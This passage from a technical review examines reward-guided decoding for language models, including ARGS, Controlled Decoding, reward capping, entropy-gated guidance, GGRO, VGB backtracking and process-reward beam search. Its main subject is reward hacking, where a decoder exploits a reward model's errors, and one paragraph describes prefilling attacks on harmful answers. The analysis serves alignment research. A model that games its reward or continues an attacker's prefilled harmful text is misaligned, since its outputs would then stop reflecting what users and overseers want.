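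SEA uses the reward model's gradients to change the token scores throughout a response. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* reports that this method often produces incoherent text. SEA lowered the Gemini judge's score on HH-RLHF from 8.03 to 7.34, although it raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge.

### When more weight doesn't even raise the reward

Wang and colleagues also found a case where Controlled Decoding lowered the reward it was designed to increase. They had Llama3-8B-Instruct write ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and trained a prefix scorer on the results. On 1,000 test prompts from HH-RLHF, the average reward dropped noticeably even at small weights and kept falling as the weight increased.

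With UltraRM, another reward model trained on human preferences, the decline was less severe. But the best weight improved the reward by only 0.06, a gain Wang and colleagues could not distinguish from noise. Neither doubling the training data nor trying other learning rates and network designs helped. ARGS, using the Skywork model directly, raised the same base model's average reward on HH-RLHF from −0.24 to 1.87.

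This looks like prefix-score error. Errors in the Skywork model can't explain why the Skywork reward itself fell, particularly since ARGS raised it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the test prompts led to responses too different from those the scorer was trained on. Another possibility is that a well-tuned chat model can write a good answer after almost any candidate token. The tokens' true values would then be nearly equal, and a larger weight would mostly amplify the scorer's noise.

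Wang and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation of Controlled Decoding in this setting. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one base model and their own implementation of the scorer, a small network that took the base model's internal representations as input. With Qwen3-8B, the same design raised the average reward on HH-RLHF from 2.76 to 3.09. The case does show that training a scorer to predict final outcomes can work worse in practice than running a reward model on fragments, even though it is better justified in theory.

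### Staying with plausible tokens

One remedy is to let the reward choose only among tokens to which the base model gives high probability. A top-k shortlist does this crudely, since it always admits k tokens. If k is 10 and the base model gives one token 99% probability, the other nine share at most 1%, yet a large enough reward score can still lead to any of them being selected.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, use a filter that adapts to the model's confidence. Their method needs two versions of a language model, one from before fine-tuning with DPO and one from after. The score of a token is the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities:

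$$A(v \mid s) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the earlier version and $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ is the later one. Tokens that fine-tuning made more likely get high scores. The decoder picks the token with the highest score without adding the usual log probability, so it behaves as if the reward weight were infinite.

Without a filter, choosing the token with the highest score typically produces degenerate text. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of "the" from 0.80 to 0.82 and that of a very rare token from 0.000001 to 0.00001. The score, which is the natural log of the ratio of the new probability to the old, is 0.02 for "the" and 2.30 for the rare token. The decoder would choose the rare token, although its high score comes from a tiny change that may be an accident of training. Words that hold a sentence together tend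 to score low because both models already assign them high probability.

The *min-α filter* removes every token whose probability under the fine-tuned model is less than α times that of the most likely token. With α = 0.1, the cutoff in this example is 0.082, so the filter removes the rare token. A third token that rose from 0.05 to 0.10 would pass, and the decoder would choose it with a score of 0.69. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, only that token passes the filter, so the score doesn't affect the choice.

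Berdoz and colleagues evaluated Alignment-Aware Decoding with a reward model they call an oracle, rather than with the score that the decoder maximizes. On UltraFeedback prompts, one of their Llama models averaged 0.68 with greedy decoding after DPO, 0.85 with best-of-2, and 2.21 with Alignment-Aware Decoding. On HH-RLHF, the gain over greedy decoding was smaller, from −1.83 to −0.97, and Alignment-Aware Decoding won 61% of the comparisons. These results are more informative than the decoder's own scores would be, but the oracle is still a reward model and may share errors with the preference data.

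The method runs two language models at every token, so best-of-2 is a fair comparison in terms of computation. It also requires an already fine-tuned model. The filter uses that model's probabilities, so it won't exclude bad behavior that the model learned during DPO.

### Bounding the reward

A simpler remedy is to cap each token's score. Wang and colleagues repeated their ARGS experiment with caps of 5 and 2, reducing any higher score to the cap. Both caps lowered the average reward, but at the larger weights both did better than uncapped ARGS when GPT-4 judged the outputs. With the cap at 2, they saw no reward hacking even as the weight rose.

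They explain this by proving that a bounded score limits the KL divergence. Suppose every prefix score lies between 0 and B. The decoder multiplies each token's base probability by at most $e^{wB}$, then divides by a total that is at least 1 because no score is negative. The log probability of a token can therefore rise by at most $wB$. Over a text of T tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL} \le T\,w\,B$$

The bound is very loose. For 128 tokens with B = 2 and w = 0.5 it is 128 nats, while best-of-1,000 sampling moves less than 6 nats from the base model. A tighter calculation gives at most $(wB)^2/8$ nats per token, which is still 16 nats for the whole text. Both bounds grow with length, so a cap that is safe for a short answer may not be safe for a long one.

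For a decoder that always picks the highest sum, as in this experiment, another consequence of the bound may be more important. A token can beat the base model's favourite only if the difference in score makes up for the difference in log probability. If scores differ by at most B, this requires

$$p(v \mid s) \ge e^{-wB}\, p(v_{\text{top}} \mid s)$$

where $v_{\text{top}}$ is the favourite. This is a min-α filter with $\alpha = e^{-wB}$, applied to the base model's probabilities. With B = 2 and w = 0.5, a token must be at least 37% as likely as the favourite. At w = 2 the requirement drops to 1.8%, and with B = 5 at the same weight it is only 0.005%, which rules out almost nothing on a shortlist of ten. That fits the finding that the tighter cap worked better at high weights.

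Neither argument fully applies to the experiment, because Wang and colleagues' caps limited scores only from above. If the favourite token scores −8 and another scores 2, the gap is still 10. Such a cap stops the decoder from pursuing extremely high scores but not from avoiding extremely low ones.

But capping also makes all answers above the cap look equally good. On the Reddit questions, it lowered Controlled Decoding's average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as the 2.95 without guidance. Wang and colleagues therefore ask how best to distribute scores between 0 and B. They prove that the user's average reward is highest when every answer above a threshold gets B and every answer below it gets 0. The threshold is the guided model's own average reward. Raising one answer's score takes probability from all the others, which increases the average reward exactly when that answer is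 better than the current average.

In practice they use a smooth version of the threshold:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = B\,\sigma\big(a\,(r(x,y) - m(x))\big)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the threshold for the prompt and $a$ controls how sharply the score rises around it. An answer gets no more than B, however far above the threshold the reward model wrongly places it. But if the reward model places an answer above the threshold when it belongs below, the reshaping can make the error larger. The proof assumes that the original reward is what the user really wants.

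The implementation also departs from the theory. The formula for the threshold contains the factor $e^{wB}$, which would be about 1,800 at one of the paper's settings (w = 0.5 and B = 15). Wang and colleagues cap this factor at 2 for numerical stability, which puts the threshold below its theoretical optimum. The good results therefore support using a smooth, bounded score, but not the theorem's exact threshold.

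GPT-4 rated the reshaped methods at least as good as the originals in 59% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the model, dataset and decoder. Two identical methods would also score above 50% on this measure, because ties count as successes. Wang and colleagues also guided ARGS with one reward model and scored the output with another. With Skywork guiding Qwen3-8B and UltraRM scoring the output, reshaping raised the average score only from −4.58 to −4.52. A gain under one of these reward models is weak evidence of a gain under the other, because they disagreed on 40% of pairs of answers, where random rankings would disagree on 50%, and chose the same best answer out of ten only 20% of the time.

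This adds very little computation. For ARGS, finding the threshold takes about 0.03 of the 14 seconds needed to generate a 128-token response. For Controlled Decoding, all the reshaping happens before the scorer is trained.

### Intervening only where the base model is uncertain

The methods so far adjust every token. Hu and colleagues use guidance only where the base model is unsure what to write, which they measure by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

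$$H(s) = -\sum_v p(v \mid s)\log p(v \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. If the entropy is above a threshold, the decoder adds the weighted prefix score. Otherwise it uses only the base model's probabilities. Thresholds of around 1.0 worked best across the models tested. With a threshold of 1.0, the decoder would not add the score when three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because the entropy is 0.90 nats, but it would add it when four tokens are equally likely, because the entropy is 1.39 nats.

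Applying guidance only where the base model is uncertain limits drift from that model in two ways. Steps without guidance add nothing to the KL divergence, and changing an uncertain choice adds less than changing a confident one. Forcing one of four equally likely tokens adds 1.39 nats, while forcing a token with a base probability of 0.01 adds 4.61.

In most of Hu and colleagues' tests, the best results came from guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens. Guiding the same share of tokens chosen at random gave worse results, so the choice of tokens matters. When they guided every token, a larger reward weight sometimes lowered the reward, as with two Qwen3 models on AlpacaEval. Guiding fewer tokens let them use larger weights without this loss.

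Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 answers per benchmark from 1 to 10, alongside a Skywork reward model that had not supplied the training rewards. These are the results on AlpacaEval:

| Base model | Judge | No guidance | Every token | Uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-4o | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | Skywork | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
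| Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Hu and colleagues take the agreement between the judges as evidence against reward hacking. The Qwen3-4B results suggest otherwise for guidance at every token. This guidance raised the Skywork score by more than 7 points but GPT-4o's rating by only 0.01, as one would expect if the decoder had exploited errors common to the Skywork reward models. Guidance only at uncertain tokens raised GPT-4o's rating by half a point. The differences between the two kinds of guidance are small for the other models, and with 100 answers they may be noise. On harmful requests, both kinds greatly improved both judges' ratings.

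The prefix scorer may deserve some of the credit. Hu and colleagues trained it with a new loss, which requires only that the *average* of a response's prefix scores match its reward:

$$L = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_\theta(s_t) - r(x,y)\Big)^2$$

When this scorer guided every token of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, they reached an average reward of 5.53 on AlpacaEval, compared with 3.13 for a scorer trained with CD-FUDGE's method, which requires every prefix score to match the final reward. But the new loss doesn't determine the score of any single prefix. For a three-token response with a reward of 3, the prefix scores (3, 3, 3) and (9, 0, 0) give the same loss.

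To check that the scores were meaningful, Hu and colleagues inserted the words "Banana elephant purple." a quarter of the way into responses. For Qwen3-1.7B on one dataset, the new scorer rated those words 4.5 standard deviations below the rest of the response, compared with 1.2 for the CD-FUDGE type of scorer. They interpret this as more faithful scoring. But a true value function wouldn't recover so quickly after the nonsense, which stays in the text and should keep lowering the expected reward. The new scorer seems to measure how good the latest words are rather than predict the final outcome, though this may still be useful for steering.

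With ten candidates and a scorer as large as the base model, guiding every token takes about ten scorer passes per token. Guiding only a fifth of the tokens reduces the average to two. The scorer still has to stay in memory, which in one test increased GPU memory use from 4.2 to 8.9 gigabytes. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the base model's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which tokens matter. If the model is confident about a harmful or false continuation, the decoder won't intervene.

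### Inserting a few tokens

Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO) also waits for high entropy but intervenes differently. Instead of adjusting the probabilities of the next token, it inserts a "nudging" token and lets the base model continue from there. It uses the gradient of the reward to pick that token. If $g_j$ is the gradient for token $j$ at a given position, replacing the current token $c$ with $j$ changes the reward by approximately

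$$R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}} \approx g_j - g_c$$

One backward pass through the reward model gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, without scoring each candidate separately. The estimate can be poor, because a gradient describes tiny changes and replacing a word is a large one. The paper itself calls the gradients noisy. (Its printed formula has a minus sign that would favour tokens expected to *lower* the reward, which contradicts the description and is probably a slip.)

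After the insertion, the base model writes until it reaches the next uncertain position. GGRO then tries further nudging tokens for the same segment, up to a set number, and keeps the version with the highest reward. It has no reward weight and picks nudging tokens without considering their probability under the base model, so it limits reward exploitation by inserting few tokens and leaving the rest to the base model.

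This can help when the base model has already started a bad answer. In a *prefilling attack*, an attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues from them. In one example from the paper, GGRO recovers from such an opening, while all 64 drafts of best-of-64 fail.

The GGRO paper evaluates the method using measures other than the reward model, including the success rate of prefilling attacks, ratings from a Gemini judge and accuracy on reasoning questions. It reports that GGRO is competitive with existing methods and more resistant to reward hacking than methods that rely on heavy sampling. The gains were larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 3-billion-parameter one. The paper describes the added computation as minimal, but each attempt requires a gradient calculation and a new segment of text. The operator also needs access to the reward model's internals,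 which an API that returns only scores doesn't provide.

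## Do small errors in the scores of unfinished texts grow with length?

Capping the scores limits how far any one token can pull a text away from the base model, but the bound that Wang and colleagues prove still grows with every token. Rohatgi and colleagues find that small errors in prefix scores can also accumulate over a long text, moving the finished texts away from the target distribution. They identify a condition under which the errors don't accumulate, and propose a decoder that corrects them by erasing tokens.

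### Whole drafts or single tokens

Whole-output rejection sampling accepts or rejects complete drafts and samples exactly from the target $p^*$. Token-level sampling would also be exact if it could reweight each token by $V$, but in practice it uses a learned approximation $\hat V$ and chooses each token with probability proportional to $p(v \mid s)\,\hat V(sv)$.

Two numbers, which the paper calls coverage coefficients, determine how long the two methods take:

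$$C_{\text{text}} = \max_y \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}, \qquad C_{\text{token}} = \max_{s,\,v} \frac{p^*(v \mid s)}{p(v \mid s)}$$

Whole-output sampling needs about $C_{\text{text}}$ complete drafts, while token-level sampling needs about $C_{\text{token}}$ tries for each of the text's H tokens. In the earlier toy case, texts are made of the letters a, b and c, and acceptable texts contain no c. The target makes a and b each 1.5 times as likely as the base model does, so $C_{\text{token}}$ is 1.5 at any length and $C_{\text{text}}$ is $1.5^H$. A 100-letter text therefore takes about 150 single-letter tries with token-level sampling, or about $4 \times 10^{17}$ complete drafts with whole-output sampling.

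The gap may be much smaller with an ordinary reward model. The ratio $p^*(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x)$ can't exceed $e^{w(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}$, so the number of drafts depends on the reward weight and the range of the rewards. It depends on length only if the range grows with length. If rewards span 10 points, the limit is about 22,000 drafts at w = 1 and about $10^{13}$ at w = 3.

### How a 10% error adds up

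In the toy case, a and b are equally good. Suppose the scorer overvalues by 10% every acceptable prefix that ends in a, and scores all other prefixes correctly. At w = 1, this is a prefix-score error of only 0.095. The decoder then chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1 = 52.4% instead of 50%.

| Length in tokens | Expected surplus of a | Surplus in standard deviations | How often one text gives the decoder away |
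|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 238 | 4.8 | 99% |

The last column shows how often an ideal observer could correctly tell from a single text whether it came from this decoder or from the exact target, compared with half the time by guessing. The surplus grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

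A larger reward weight $w$ also increases the surplus. For a small prefix-score error of ε and a text of length $H$, the surplus is about $w\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/2$ standard deviations, so tripling the weight has the same effect as making the text nine times as long.

The decoder still never writes c in this example, so the whole-output reward doesn't fall, but the probabilities of the acceptable texts change. A text of 10,000 letters with equal numbers of a and b is about 85,000 times less likely than it should be. If a were an exclamation mark and b a full stop, the output would contain too many exclamation marks, although neither the reward nor the base model favours them.

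This visible surplus appears only because all the errors favour the same letter. If the scorer overvalued a after a random half of the prefixes and b after the rest, the texts would contain the usual share of each letter. The probabilities of individual texts would still be wrong, and the KL divergence from the target would be just as large.

That divergence is about 0.0011 nats per token, or 0.11 nats for 100 tokens and 11 for 10,000. It grows in proportion to length and, for small errors, to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts it to a quarter. An appendix to the paper claims that the loss is proportional to the error itself in a version of the example. The proof seems mistaken because it includes only the term for the token whose probability rises and omits the negative terms for the tokens whose probability falls.

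The same 10% error doesn't grow with length when it is in the scores of finished texts. If a scorer overvalues some complete drafts by 10% and scores the rest correctly, the error changes the probability of any event by at most 2.4 percentage points when sampling from those drafts. This limit holds for 10 tokens or 10,000, because the error applies only once to each text.

The contrast assumes that the whole-output error stays at 10% for long texts, but it might not. A reward model could overrate each "a" by 10%, and it would then score a text with 50 of them 117 times too high. Sampling exactly from that reward's target distribution would produce the same surplus as the faulty prefix scores did.

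### When errors don't compound

To see where the growth comes from, write out the probability that the token-level decoder gives to a whole text. Let $s_i$ be the prefix after $i$ tokens:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{\hat V(y)}{N(x)}\prod_{i=1}^{H-1}\frac{\hat V(s_i)}{N(s_i)}, \qquad N(s) = \sum_v p(v \mid s)\,\hat V(sv)$$

$\hat V(s)$ is the scorer's direct value for a prefix, and $N(s)$ is the value implied by its scores one token later. If the two agree for every prefix, the product equals 1, and the decoder samples exactly from the base distribution reweighted by $\hat V(y)$, the scores of finished texts. If they disagree, almost every token adds another wrong factor to the product. In the example, this factor is 1.048 after each a and 0.952 after each b.

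Rohatgi and colleagues call scores *consistent* when the two values always agree. Exact prefix scores satisfy the same recursion. Consistent scores needn't be correct, but they are the exact values for *some* whole-output reward. Suppose every score is within a factor κ of the correct value. For inconsistent scores, the paper bounds the total variation distance by $H\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$, where $H$ is the output length in tokens. At κ = 1.1, this bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible distance, once the output reaches three tokens. For consistent scores, the bound is $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$, which is 0.44 at κ = 1.1 for any length.

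A decoder with consistent but slightly wrong scores therefore behaves like one with a slightly wrong reward model. The harm that is specific to scoring prefixes comes from scores that contradict each other from one token to the next, and so match no whole-output reward. (One can always work backwards from a decoder's output and construct a reward that would explain it. The trouble is that this reward may be far from the one the decoder was supposed to follow.)

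Nothing forces most scorers in use to be consistent. Regression on final outcomes, as in FUDGE and Controlled Decoding, fits each prefix's score to the data without requiring it to agree with the scores that follow. Controlled Decoding's plain average is inconsistent even when it is exact. If a prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, depending on the next token, its average is 0, so at w = 1 the decoder gives it a value of $e^0 = 1$. But the values one token later, $e^6$ and $e^{-6}$, average about 202.

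### Does a reward for every token solve the problem?

A scorer can be made consistent by training a second language model $\tilde\pi$ and multiplying the value of a prefix $s$ by $\tilde\pi(v \mid s)/p(v \mid s)$ when token $v$ is added. When the decoder averages over next tokens, the base probabilities cancel and those of $\tilde\pi$ add up to one, so the average equals the value of $s$. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why Zhixuan Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that such implicit value functions guide individual tokens better than explicitly trained ones.

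This is encouraging for models that reward each token, but it doesn't show that they are safe. GenARM, for example, adds $w \log \pi_r(v \mid s)$ without dividing by the base probability, so its values generally don't satisfy the condition. Even a ratio of the right form loses consistency when an operator changes the reward weight. If the base model gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and $\tilde\pi$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the ratios average 1 at w = 1, as they should, but at w = 2 the ratios are squared and average 1.64.

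A deeper problem is that the guarantee also requires the scores of *whole* texts to stay within the factor κ, which consistency does not ensure. A model $\tilde\pi$ that writes *a* 52.4% of the time is consistent, but it produces the same surplus as before, and its value for a text of 100 *a*'s is about 105 times too high. Consistency stops 10% errors from compounding, but a model that learns one token at a time may have errors far larger than 10% on long texts.

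### A score that arrives one token late

Prefix scores can also fail without favouring any continuation. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, and $w\,r$ is the number of 1s in the finished text. The target therefore writes 1 with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73%. The scorer, however, gives each prefix the correct value for the prefix one token shorter.

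Every score is then within a factor of 1.9 of the right one. But both candidates for the next token get the same score, because the scores don't yet depend on that token. The decoder therefore writes a 1 half the time, as the base model would without guidance. The divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per token, or 12 nats over 100 tokens.

The late scores do contain information. Once the decoder has written a 0, the scores at the next step are lower than they would have been after a 1. A decoder that only moves forward can't use this information, because it can't go back and change the 0.

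### Letting the decoder erase

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose is a random walk called VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It generalizes a method that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems. From a prefix $s$, the walk can add a token or erase the last one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

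$$\text{add } v:\ p(v \mid s)\,\hat V(sv) \qquad\qquad \text{erase the last token: } \hat V(s)$$

The weights for adding a token are the same as in ordinary token-level sampling. If the scores are exact, these weights sum to $V(s)$, so the walk goes forward and back equally often. Errors in the scores change this balance in a useful way. With the late scores, after writing a 0, the walk erases it 65% of the time, compared with only 41% for a 1. With the 10% overvaluation, it erases an $a$ 51.2% of the time and a $b$ 48.8%.

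These small corrections produce exactly the right distribution over finished texts. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between a prefix and the same prefix minus its last token equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the longer prefix's base probability times its score. A finished text $y$ has only one such link, since nothing can follow it, so the walk visits it in proportion to $p(y \mid x)\,\hat V(y)$. This is the target distribution if the score of each finished text is the true $e^{w\,r(x,y)}$. The scores of unfinished texts affect only how long the walk takes to settle.

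The main theorem assumes that every prefix score is within a factor κ of the correct value and that the whole-output reward is available exactly. Under these assumptions, the walk takes on the order of $\kappa^4H^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Scores that are off by a factor of 2 can therefore require 16 times as many steps as exact scores. The walk may also end at an unfinished text and have to start again, which raises the total to the order of $H^3$. A known modification reduces this to $H^2$. For a text of 1,000 tokens, $H^2$ is still a million steps before any constants, while ordinary token-level sampling takes a thousand.

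### What the guarantee needs

A uniform bound on every prefix is hard for a learned scorer to meet. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that requires the scores to be accurate only on average, over prefixes of texts drawn from the target, and doesn't require an exact final reward. The guarantee is much weaker. For 100 tokens, an average error factor of 1.1 and a failure rate of 10%, texts making up 90% of the target's probability are each generated with at least about 1/58,000 of their target probability. The bound on running time also rises to the order of $H^5$. The theorem still rules out a shortfall that grows exponentially with length, and sampling several outputs and keeping the best can partly offset the shortfall that remains.

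Accuracy on the base model's own texts, which CD-FUDGE and Value Augmented Sampling use to train their scorers, isn't enough for any such result. In the paper's counterexample, the base model writes random 0s and 1s, and only texts that begin with a long run of 0s can get any reward. With 32 tokens and 16 required zeros, one particular ending accounts for about half of the target's probability. The scorer is perfect for the first 16 tokens and then rates all endings the same.

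Averaged over the base model's texts, the scorer's error is less than 0.002%, because only one in 65,536 of those texts starts with 16 zeros. Guided texts nearly always start that way, and the scorer's scores then don't indicate which ending is right, so no decoder that relies on this scorer and the base model can reliably find the right one. Low mean squared error in the log scores isn't sufficient either, even under both the base and target distributions.

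Backtracking also doesn't correct errors in the reward model, because VGB converges to the target for whichever reward model supplies the final scores. When that model's values for finished texts are within a factor of 1.1 of the truth, no text's probability is off by more than a factor of 1.21, and this bound doesn't grow with length. If the values are badly wrong, better sampling reproduces their errors more closely. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives an example from a different guided sampler, on a question about the guide words in a dictionary. A majority vote among the base model's unguided answers was correct, but the scorer gave higher scores to reasoning that confused guide words with words of related meaning, and guidance pulled the samples toward the wrong answer.

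### What happened in the experiments

All the rewards in Rohatgi and colleagues' experiments are yes-or-no checks that a program can run, so the experiments don't test reward models of human preferences. The version of VGB they tested also stops at the first finished text it reaches. This saves time, but they acknowledge that it can bias the output, and the theorems don't cover this version.

They first trained scorers for the toy task with a, b and c. For texts of 5 to 10 letters, VGB came closer to the target than token-level sampling, and its advantage grew with length. Both methods used the true reward at the last letter, so both produced only acceptable texts and differed only in which ones they produced.

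Another synthetic task also produced late scores. Each text consists of 8 to 10 blocks of four or five bits, and the last bit of each block shows whether the earlier bits contain an odd number of 1s. A text is acceptable if all these last bits are 0. The second-to-last bit of a block already determines whether its last bit will be 0, but neural networks are slow to learn whether a count is odd and quick to learn to read the last bit. A scorer that has learned only to read the last bit leaves the choice of the deciding bit to chance, so a forward-only decoder gets all the blocks of an 8-block text right about once in 256 attempts. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found acceptable texts faster than token-level sampling, even in running time.

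The most detailed results come from bracket strings. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on balanced strings of round and square brackets, in which 80% of the brackets were square. They then asked it to complete an opening of only round brackets, and its completions were nearly always wrong. A scorer trained on 10,000 of the model's completions guided the decoding and also scored the finished strings. The table shows results for 3,000 completions per method.

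| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-level sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Highest-scoring of 8 sampled tokens at each step | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB was far more accurate than token-level sampling without losing variety, but it took 23 times as many steps. Always keeping the highest-scoring token was slightly more accurate than VGB but much less varied. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, eliminated most of the extra steps.

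The table leaves out an obvious alternative to VGB, running token-level sampling several times and keeping the completion with the best final score. At 58% accuracy, three attempts would include at least one correct completion 93% of the time and take only 51 steps. Whether this would match VGB depends on how often the learned scorer gives a correct completion the highest score, and choosing by score might reduce variety.

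The bracket task also shows that, in practice, the score can take several tokens to reflect a mistake. In one test, token-level sampling most often made its first irreparable mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens. The average score then dropped quickly over the following tokens, well before the end, so a decoder that could erase tokens could use the drop as a signal to backtrack.

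In another test with 12 unfamiliar openings, the decoders used the true reward at the end, and Rohatgi and colleagues compared where the opening brackets fell with where they should have fallen. VGB's error was lower for all 12 openings, averaging 0.25 against 0.39 for token-level sampling. The version with momentum did no better than token-level sampling. Whole-output rejection sampling, which makes no such error, needed an average of 604 steps, only about 45% more than VGB's 416, because the outputs were too short for the exponential growth in its steps to have much effect.

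In one of two tasks that used Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model wrote test cases for a small Python function in at most 32 tokens. VGB's error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0), compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for token-level sampling. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the lists and on the share of distinct test cases. In a separate accuracy comparison on this task, VGB had an advantage when the scorer's input was the base model's internal representation averaged over all the tokens written so far, but not when it was the representation of only the latest token.

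The other task was the one-sentence story without the letter "e", where ordinary token-level sampling wrote "hamburgars". VGB needs no trained scorer for this task. A prefix gets the value $\alpha^{H-h}$ if its $h$ tokens contain no "e", and zero otherwise. α cancels out in token-level sampling because every allowed candidate has the same length, but in VGB it affects how often the walk erases a token. If $q$ is the base model's probability that the next token has no "e", the odds of erasing rather than continuing are α to $q$. With α = 0.3, the walk erases 30% of the time when $q$ is 0.7. After an opening like "two hamburg", where $q$ might be 0.01, it would erase 97% of the time.

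Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini more often judged VGB's sentences more coherent, and a larger Qwen model gave them a higher probability. Rohatgi and colleagues repeated the test with 8, 16 and 32 tokens, the closest the experiments come to measuring how errors grow with length in ordinary English. VGB's advantage in probability increased with length. Its win rate rose between 8 and 16 tokens but was about the same at 32. Token-level sampling also sometimes got stuck after a prefix that the base model could hardly continue without an "e", and it needed 148,251 steps to produce one 16-token sentence.

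Later work applies the idea of erasing in other settings. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) proves that VGB belongs to a broader family of random walks that can return to earlier states. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts it to language models that fill in tokens in any order, and finds that the walk still settles quickly when the scores of partial texts are off by a large factor. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends it to continuous outputs such as images. Under that paper's assumptions, scoring errors leave the target unchanged but can slow the walk, and when compute is limited, the extra evaluations can cancel out the gains.

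## What happens when a search keeps only the best-scoring partial answers?

VGB corrects a bad choice by erasing it. Another safeguard is to develop several partial answers at once and discard the lowest-scoring ones along the way. The evidence on how well this works comes from mathematical reasoning. The scorer there is a *process reward model*, which judges the correctness of each step in a solution, unlike the token-level scoring for human preference in ARGS or Controlled Decoding. A program can also check the final answer, so researchers can measure quality without a second reward model.

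### How step-level beam search works

In step-level beam search, the base model writes N candidates for the first step of a solution. The process reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best w. The base model then writes N/w continuations of each remaining prefix, which gives N candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are finished. With N = 16 and w = 4, the search keeps four prefixes at each step and tries four continuations of each.

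Joo and Klabjan point out in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) that this search becomes best-of-N when each prefix has only one continuation. Then w = N, so the search discards nothing until every solution is finished. When w = 1, the search is greedy and follows a single solution. Blockwise Controlled Decoding is nearly the same as this greedy version, but it uses blocks of a fixed length instead of reasoning steps.

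Process reward models differ in what they estimate. Some are trained on human labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect. Others are value functions trained on *rollouts*, in which a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step and the share of correct answers becomes that step's label. The two types can disagree because the language model may fail to reach the right answer after a correct step, or reach it after an incorrect one.

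### A scorer that even best-of-N could exploit

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a PaLM 2 model on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. Before searching, they trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a public dataset of human step labels, but it was easy to exploit even with best-of-N. They suspect this was because GPT-4 wrote the dataset's solutions, which differ from PaLM 2's. They then trained a replacement on rollouts from their own base model.

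With the new scorer, the best method depended on how hard the problem was for the base model. Snell and colleagues chose the search method and its settings separately for each difficulty level, and at some compute budgets this nearly beat best-of-N with a quarter of the computation. However, they didn't count the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 sampled solutions per question. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also reports that the best strategy depends on the base model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

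### An advantage that disappears with more samples

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that search helps when it produces few solutions but hurts when it produces many. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and on the easier GSM8K word problems, and tried two scorers, a process reward model and an outcome value model. The outcome value model learns to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right, much like FUDGE's classifier.

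They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct, and compared beam search with the same number of independent samples. The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH, where Level 5 is the hardest.

| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
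| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

The comparison gave search an advantage, because the base model wrote eight candidates per step for every solution search finished. Search with 32 finished solutions therefore generated roughly eight times as much text as 32 independent samples, but still solved fewer problems. When the researchers left the hardest level out of training, the gap widened, growing from 23.9 to 32.8 points for the outcome value model on Level 5.

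Beam search is at a disadvantage when measured by coverage, though, because its 32 solutions may all share one early prefix, while independent samples stay varied. Higher coverage also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, since an operator who has to return a single answer needs a way to recognize the correct one.

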